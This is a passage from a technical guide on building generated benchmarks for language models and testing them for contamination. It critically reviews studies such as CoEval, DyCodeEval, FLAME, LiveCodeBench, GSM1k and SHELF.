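MMLU has little novelty in this sense, because its ranking of models has a 94% correlation with that of ARC, an older set of science questions. Li and colleagues had GPT-4 search for difficult topics on which models ranked differently than on existing benchmarks. In history, Gemini Pro was among the strongest models on existing benchmarks but did worse than some much smaller models on questions about Fordism, a system of mass production. Overall, the correlation with existing rankings was 27% lower than for benchmarks written by people.

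A surprising ranking can reveal a weakness that older benchmarks missed, but it is little evidence of whether the items are new. A set of original Python tasks would have no novelty by this measure if models ranked exactly as their old benchmark scores would predict. Contamination can even increase the score, because a weak model that had trained on the new items could rise to the top and make the ranking look very novel. Small sets can produce new rankings by chance, which is one reason Li and colleagues also look for sets on which the models' scores are well spread out.

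### Choosing a gate

A builder needs a check that can accept or reject a single task before any model takes the evaluation. AutoBencher's measure can't do this because it needs many models' scores on a whole set. The KL divergence can't either, because it describes a whole set and can miss individual copies. Both are useful only for comparing sets. For example, the builder could generate one batch with a novelty instruction and one without, run UMAP once on both batches and the reference set together, and compare the batches' KL scores and diversity. The batches should be the same size and should already have passed the correctness checks.

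One part of the KL formula, the distance to the nearest old item, does apply to single tasks. Like a similarity score, it works better for deciding which tasks to read first than for rejecting them automatically.

The judge from the duplicate search can accept or reject new tasks, because it compares each one with specific old tasks. Asking a model whether a task is original and accepting every "yes" is much riskier. A "no" that names a specific source is more useful, because a person can look up the source.

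A required technique can also be a gate if a program or reviewer can check for it and the known solutions don't already use it. For example, the team might require every task to combine at least two operations in a way that no reference solution does. A judge can then compare the new solution's steps with those of the closest reference solutions. The list-flattening task with "no inner lists left" would fail. A task that flattens a list and then removes repeated values might pass, but only if no reference solution already does both.

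## Testing whether a generated evaluation resists memorisation

The team in the running example now has 500 tasks that passed every check. It can still test the set as a whole, either by comparing its text with existing benchmarks or by measuring whether memorising old items raises a model's score. Developers of generated evaluations often rely on text comparison and sometimes claim more than it can support.

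### Text comparison

Apartsin and Aperstein (2026), in *CoEval*, describe a system that ranks models on tasks that have no trustworthy benchmark. A group of models writes the questions, answers them and grades the answers. To check for contamination, the researchers compared 400 generated items with 491 items from five public benchmarks of news summaries, code and science questions. None of the 110,784 different 13-grams in the public items occurs in a generated item.

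This result rules out long word-for-word copies from those 491 items, but little else. Two of the five benchmarks, the news collections XSum and CNN/DailyMail, together contain more than 500,000 articles. If all 400 generated items were exact copies of articles picked at random from these collections, a comparison with 491 randomly chosen articles would find 400 × 491/500,000 matches on average, or about 0.4, so the most likely result would still be zero matches.

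Most of the 13-grams also probably come from news articles and code, because there are about 226 per public item, far more than a short science question can contain. A generated science question therefore had few realistic chances to match.

Apartsin and Aperstein acknowledge that an n-gram test can't show what was in a model's training data, but they call the items contamination-free because the system writes new ones for every run. This follows only if the generator doesn't reproduce old items, which models sometimes do.

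*League of LLMs* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2025) used a larger reference set and shorter n-grams. In its system, eight models take turns writing a question, which the other seven answer and grade.

| Subject | Reference questions | Average 5-gram overlap | Average embedding similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 9,322 from MATH500, AIME 2024 and GSM8K | 5.11% | 0.49 |
| Programming | 1,219 from LiveCodeBench and HumanEval | 5.90% | 0.57 |

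Average overlap can't establish the researchers' conclusion that the generated questions aren't simple paraphrases of existing ones. The main experiment had 40 questions per subject. If two of a subject's questions were exact copies and the other 38 had no overlap, the average would be 5%. More likely, many questions share a few stock phrases, but only the individual scores could confirm this.

The similarity figures are no more conclusive. *DyCodeEval* (Chen, Pusarla and Ray, 2025) gave HumanEval and MBPP problems new stories while keeping the original solutions valid, so every rewritten problem is meant to be a semantic duplicate. Yet the average similarity to the originals was only 0.59. For MBPP, the BLEU score was 0.02, which means the rewritten problems shared almost no wording with the originals. The two studies used different embedding models, so their similarity figures are hard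 to compare directly, but an average near 0.6 doesn't rule out duplicates.

Calling an evaluation "contamination-free" is a claim about everything the tested models were trained on, including reworded versions of its items, which n-gram filters mostly miss. The CoEval test supports the narrower claim that no generated item shares 13 consecutive words with any of 491 named public items.

### Scores on memorised and fresh questions

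Apartsin and Aperstein also tested behaviour by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small open model, until it had memorised 200 questions from SciQ, a public set of science questions. They then compared the fine-tuned model with the original and with GPT-4o-mini, a much stronger model, on those questions and on 100 fresh ones.

| Model | 200 questions used for fine-tuning | 100 fresh questions | Gap |
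|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B before fine-tuning | 0.625 | 0.53 | 0.095 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B after fine-tuning | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.845 | 0.81 | 0.035 |

The tiny model beats GPT-4o-mini on the memorised questions but falls behind it on the fresh ones. The original model also did better on the first set, which suggests that those questions are easier, so memorisation doesn't account for all of the tiny model's 0.26 gap between the two sets. Subtracting the original model's gap, rounded to 0.10, leaves 0.16 as the estimated effect of memorisation.

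Fine-tuning raised the score by 0.375 on the 200 questions and by 0.21 on the fresh questions, so more than half of the gain carried over to questions the model hadn't seen. Apartsin and Aperstein treat the fresh score as the model's real capability, but the model may have learned habits that help only with SciQ-style questions. Spiesberger and colleagues found gains of this kind on unseen murder mysteries. A control test on a related science benchmark would have helped to separate these explanations.

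The samples are also small. If the scores are independent, the estimate of 0.16 is about two standard errors from zero, and GPT-4o-mini's lead on the fresh questions is about 1.2 standard errors.

The fresh questions were held-out items, and the researchers don't say that CoEval generated them. The experiment therefore supports using fresh questions from any source, but it doesn't test whether generated questions are fresh.

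### Guessing hidden answer options

Another way to check for memorisation in multiple-choice tests is to hide a wrong option and ask the model to fill it in. A model can often work out the right answer, but it is unlikely to produce the exact wording of a wrong one unless it has seen the question before. In an earlier study, GPT-4 correctly guessed 57% of the missing options in MMLU.

*Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) used this test on FLAME, a system that generated 1,854 questions about machine learning and finance from five textbooks. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the questions, and Claude Opus 4.6 checked them. Before generating questions, the system removed the textbooks' own exercises so that the generator wouldn't copy them.

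For the guessing test, the researchers kept only questions whose options were numbers, formulas or phrases of at most five words. They hid one wrong option and showed the model the question and any options before the hidden one. A guess counted only if it matched the hidden option exactly. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 guessed far fewer options correctly in the FLAME questions than in three existing benchmarks.

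A small percentage of the guesses on FLAME questions were still correct. Islam and colleagues suggest that some questions contain a pattern that gives the next option away, but they didn't test this. If the first three options are 5%, 10% and 15%, for example, 20% is an obvious guess. The last option in every FLAME question is "None of the above", which would also be easy to guess if it was ever hidden. Two of the three tested models had also been used to build the benchmark, so Gemini might have generated the same wrong answer during construction and again during the test.

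The options in the older benchmarks may also have been easier to guess for reasons unrelated to memory. A set of new handwritten questions in the same format would show how often models guess correctly on questions they have not seen before.

The FLAME questions didn't exist when these models were trained, so a model could remember their options only if the generator had copied them from somewhere. The low rates are therefore mainly evidence against such copying, and they can't predict whether later models will memorise the benchmark once people have copied it across the web.

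### New stories for old problems

DyCodeEval doesn't try to invent new problems. It starts with an existing one and changes everything except the algorithm:

1. A model proposes realistic settings, such as banking or health care, and the system picks one at random.
2. A model gives each input a meaning in that setting.
3. A model rewrites the problem to fit.
4. A model checks that the meaning is unchanged and that the original solution still fits. If either check fails, the process starts again.

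In one example, the original problem asks for a function that splits a string into words at commas or spaces. In the new version, a developer of a recommendation system has to break users' posts into words to find keywords. The original solution and tests still apply, so no new ones are needed.

Chen, Pusarla and Ray tested the method on models they had deliberately contaminated by fine-tuning them on the original benchmark. They report pass@3 for the original problems and, for the rewritten ones, a variant in which each of the three attempts is at a different version of the problem.

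| Model | Original problems | Rewritten problems |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22% | 17% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, contaminated | 82% | 13% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 35% | 31% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, contaminated | 88% | 24% |

Contamination greatly raised scores on the original problems but slightly lowered them on the rewritten ones. This is the clearest evidence that a generated evaluation can resist a known leak. The result is surprising because the contaminated models had been trained on solutions that also solve the rewritten problems.

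The likely explanation is that these small models had learned to connect each solution with one exact wording, and that fine-tuning had damaged their general ability. A larger model that has seen many versions of an exercise may well recognise it in a new story. When Yang, Chiang and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model on reworded HumanEval problems, its score on the originals more than doubled. The DyCodeEval results therefore show resistance to memorised wording, which is a weaker property than resistance to memorised solutions.

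Models that hadn't been deliberately contaminated also did worse on the rewritten problems. CodeLlama-13B fell from 48% to 37%, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 72% to 64%. This may be because the originals were in their training data, but the rewriting may also have made the problems harder. Chen, Pusarla and Ray mention that some new versions contain so much extra information that they could confuse a reader.

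To allow for this, they plotted many models' scores on both versions and looked for models that didn't fit the trend. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B did unusually well on the originals of both benchmarks, given its scores on the rewritten versions. This makes contamination plausible, although a model could also stand out because it handles long stories badly.

The quality of the generator matters too. In a manual check, 95% of the problems rewritten by Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept their meaning, compared with 83% for the cheaper Claude 3.5 Haiku. At a 5% error rate, about eight of HumanEval's 164 problems would be faulty, and a correct answer to a faulty problem may fail the original tests.

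Chen, Pusarla and Ray also calculate how often the system would repeat itself. With 50 settings and 50 sets of meanings for each, there are N = 2,500 combinations per problem. The chance of at least one repeat among M versions is roughly

1 − exp(−M(M − 1)/2N),

or about 2% for ten versions and 51% for 60. This calculation covers only repeated combinations of setting and meaning. Two versions with different stories still have the same solution, so publishing one of them gives future models a semantic duplicate of all the others.

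### A comparison of 20 mitigation strategies

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 20 strategies for updating a benchmark in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* The strategies either modify the benchmark's questions or generate new ones from them. They used ten models, five benchmarks and two contamination scenarios in their experiments.

Earlier studies had mostly compared overall accuracy, which can be misleading. Suppose a model answers the first two of four questions correctly, and then only the last two after an update. Its accuracy is 50% both times, although every individual result has changed. Sun, Wang and colleagues therefore compared results question by question, using two measures:

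- Fidelity is high if an uncontaminated model gets the same questions right in the original and updated versions.
- Contamination resistance is high if a model gets the same updated questions right before and after training on leaked benchmark data.

No strategy was significantly more resistant on all five benchmarks than leaving the benchmark unchanged, and none balanced the two measures well. Some tension between the measures is expected, because a light rewording keeps the question the same, so a memorised answer still works, while a larger change can make it a different question with a different difficulty. A strategy could still work well on one benchmark, as rewriting apparently did for DyCodeEval.

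Fidelity matters less to a team that writes new tasks, because it has no originals to match. But it can use the idea of resistance to test its own set directly:

1. Fine-tune one copy of an open model on HumanEval and MBPP, with several rewordings of each problem.
2. Fine-tune a second copy on the same amount of similar material from elsewhere.
3. Give both copies the 500 new tasks and compare their scores.

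If the new tasks are independent of the reference set, the two copies should score about the same. The rewordings matter because the models in the DyCodeEval experiment seem to have learned only the original wording. With 500 tasks and scores around 50%, the difference has a standard error of about three points, so a lead of less than six points could be chance. The test can't detect duplicates of material outside the reference set.

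### Recent contest problems and handwritten sets

Builders can also avoid generated items. Jain, Han and colleagues (2024) designed *LiveCodeBench* to keep collecting problems from contest sites such as LeetCode and to record when each one appeared, so researchers can test a model only on problems published after its training cutoff. DeepSeek's coding models did much worse on LeetCode problems from September 2023 onward, which suggests that they had been trained on many of the earlier ones.

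People write these problems and the contest sites check them, so the quality is usually high, but nobody controls their difficulty. Chen, Pusarla and Ray object that a model may score lower on recent problems only because they are harder. The supply also depends on the contests, and a team that needs tasks on an unusual subject may find none.

A generation date is weaker evidence of novelty than a publication date. Contest organisers usually want problems that experienced participants haven't seen. Generated items face no such requirement unless the builder adds one, and the generator learned mostly from text that other models were also trained on.

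Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write GSM1k, a set of about 1,000 new school mathematics problems in the style of GSM8K. They matched the two sets on how often people solved the problems, how many steps the solutions took and how large the answers were, so extra difficulty is an unlikely explanation if a model does worse on GSM1k.

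Some model families did clearly worse on GSM1k than on GSM8K, while the leading models showed little sign of having memorised GSM8K. Islam and colleagues cite 13% as the largest drop, and Bommarito (2026), in *SHELF*, cites eight points, probably because they used different versions of the GSM1k paper.

Handwritten sets are also a useful comparison for generated ones. Bommarito cites a study in which models wrote new versions of two reading-comprehension datasets. The new items followed the guidelines for human writers but were easier for models than the originals. A high score on a generated set can therefore come from easy items as well as from memorisation.

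### What the generation date guarantees

SHELF is itself a generated benchmark, with 62,899 documents written by 25 models to test how well software can sort and find library material by subject, genre and other features. Bommarito nevertheless argues that synthetic generation is a weaker guard against contamination than people often assume, partly because reworded test items can escape n-gram checks.

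Bommarito claims that the embedding models in the main comparison can't have been trained on the documents, because the models are older and all the documents date from November 2025 or later. The claim doesn't extend to four newer language models in a separate comparison, which may have been trained on the public release.

This claim is a good example for other builders because it is easy to verify and covers only the generated texts, not the ideas in them. A team can make the same claim about its 500 tasks if it knows the training cutoffs of the tested models.

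SHELF also provides rare evidence on the effect of discouraging particular words in a prompt. The documents often repeated the names of their assigned topics, which made them easier to classify. Bommarito tried telling the generators to develop the subject without using the topic words as labels. The share of documents containing topic words fell from 82.2% to 4.4% for one generator and from 61.5% to 23.1% for another.

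But the documents also drifted from their topics. Topic coverage fell by 11.7 percentage points (interval 3.4 to 19.5), as scored by a judge that wasn't told which prompt produced each document. When the prompt also explained what the topic meant, the drop was 6.5 points, which could be due to chance. Bommarito kept the original prompt. This drift is another reason to check coverage after banning words, though it might be welcome when the aim is to avoid old items.

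The first version of the project's automatic word check flagged 15% to 20% of the documents, mostly by mistake, because it treated any use of a label as a violation. Without a manual review, that rate would have suggested a serious problem. Bommarito then limited the check to words presented as labels, for example in a heading or before a colon. The revised check flagged less than 2.5% of the earlier documents and less than 0.5% of the newer ones.

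### Releasing items in a form that models can't learn from

Even a completely new set starts to become less useful as a test once it is published, because models can train on it. Al-Lawati and colleagues propose to prevent this by releasing benchmarks in a form that models can answer but can't usefully train on. They call these contamination-resistant datasets.

The proposal relies on the fact that training on a question requires its tokens, while answering it requires only the internal state a model reaches after reading it. This state consists mainly of the key-value cache, a set of stored vectors that the model uses to refer back to earlier tokens. A builder would run the questions through a widely used model and publish the resulting states with the answers in plain text, but not the questions.

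Such a dataset has to meet three requirements. Recovering the questions must be too difficult or expensive to do at scale, models must give about the same answers as they would to the plain text, and the states must be convertible for use with other models. The last requirement is hard to meet because each model has its own internal representation, but Al-Lawati and colleagues cite research suggesting that these representations are becoming more alike and that fairly simple mathematical mappings can connect them. Their paper argues for a research direction and calls on others to develop the methods and platforms.

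Keeping the questions secret may be especially hard. If a model can answer a question from its stored state, someone could probably resume from that state and ask the model to repeat the question. An evaluator would also need access to the tested model's internals, which companies rarely give to outsiders.

The method would prevent only future leaks. If the reworded list-flattening task were released this way, a model that had learned the solution to MBPP 297 could still use that solution. A builder would have to find such duplicates before converting the set, and outside researchers could no longer read the questions to look for any the builder missed.

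### What to report

A report on a generated evaluation should include these details:

- **Reference set:** the names, versions and sizes of the collections, and the date of any web search. "Existing benchmarks" is too vague.
- **Banned-keyword list:** the full list, the matching rules, and whether the builder used it as an instruction, a filter or both.
- **Rejection counts:** the number of items that each check removed, repaired or sent back.
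- **Thresholds:** the length of the n-grams, the similarity cutoff with the name of the embedding model, and the instructions for any model judge. The highest scores are more useful than the average.
- **Hand-checked sample:** how many items people read, how they were chosen, and how many were duplicates or faulty.
- **Control benchmark:** the same models' scores on an old public benchmark and, if possible, on a new handwritten set of similar difficulty.
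- **Generator and date:** the exact model version, the settings, the dates of generation, and the training cutoffs of the tested models where known.
- **Plan for replacement:** what the builder will publish, what it will keep private, and when it will generate a new set.

FLAME reports useful rejection counts. Of its 2,080 candidate questions, 1,890 passed the final check at once, 116 passed after repairs and eight were discarded. These add up to 2,014, so it is unclear what happened to the other 66. A later step removed 151 questions because they were too similar to others from the same chapter. It removed 13% of the candidates in corporate finance and 3% in machine learning. This difference, which a single total would not show, suggests that the generator repeated itself more in corporate finance.

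Checking a random sample by hand can only put an upper limit on the share of duplicates. If reviewers find none among 100 tasks, the true share could still be about 3%, or 15 tasks out of 500. Checking by hand also takes time. The experts who reviewed FLAME for correctness spent an average of 24 minutes on each question, and searching for older versions of a task could take longer.

### When to generate a new set

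The simplest rule is to replace a public test set before testing a model whose training cutoff falls after the set's release. The risk of memorisation can begin before release if the team has sent the tasks to a commercial model whose provider trains on its logs.

To check for a leak, the team could publish 250 randomly chosen tasks and keep the other 250 private. If a later model does much better on the public half, it has probably seen those tasks. At this size, the difference has a standard error of about 4.5 points, so only a lead of nine points or more would be clear. Training on the public tasks may also help with the private ones, as the fresh SciQ questions showed, so equal scores don't prove that nothing leaked.

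Before releasing a new set, the team should add the old one to the reference set and run every check again. It should also test a few older models on the new set, so it can tell whether a change in scores comes from the models or the tasks. Chen, Pusarla and Ray generated ten versions of their benchmarks and found that scores hardly varied between them, but all ten came from the same original problems. Sets of entirely new tasks will probably vary more in difficulty.
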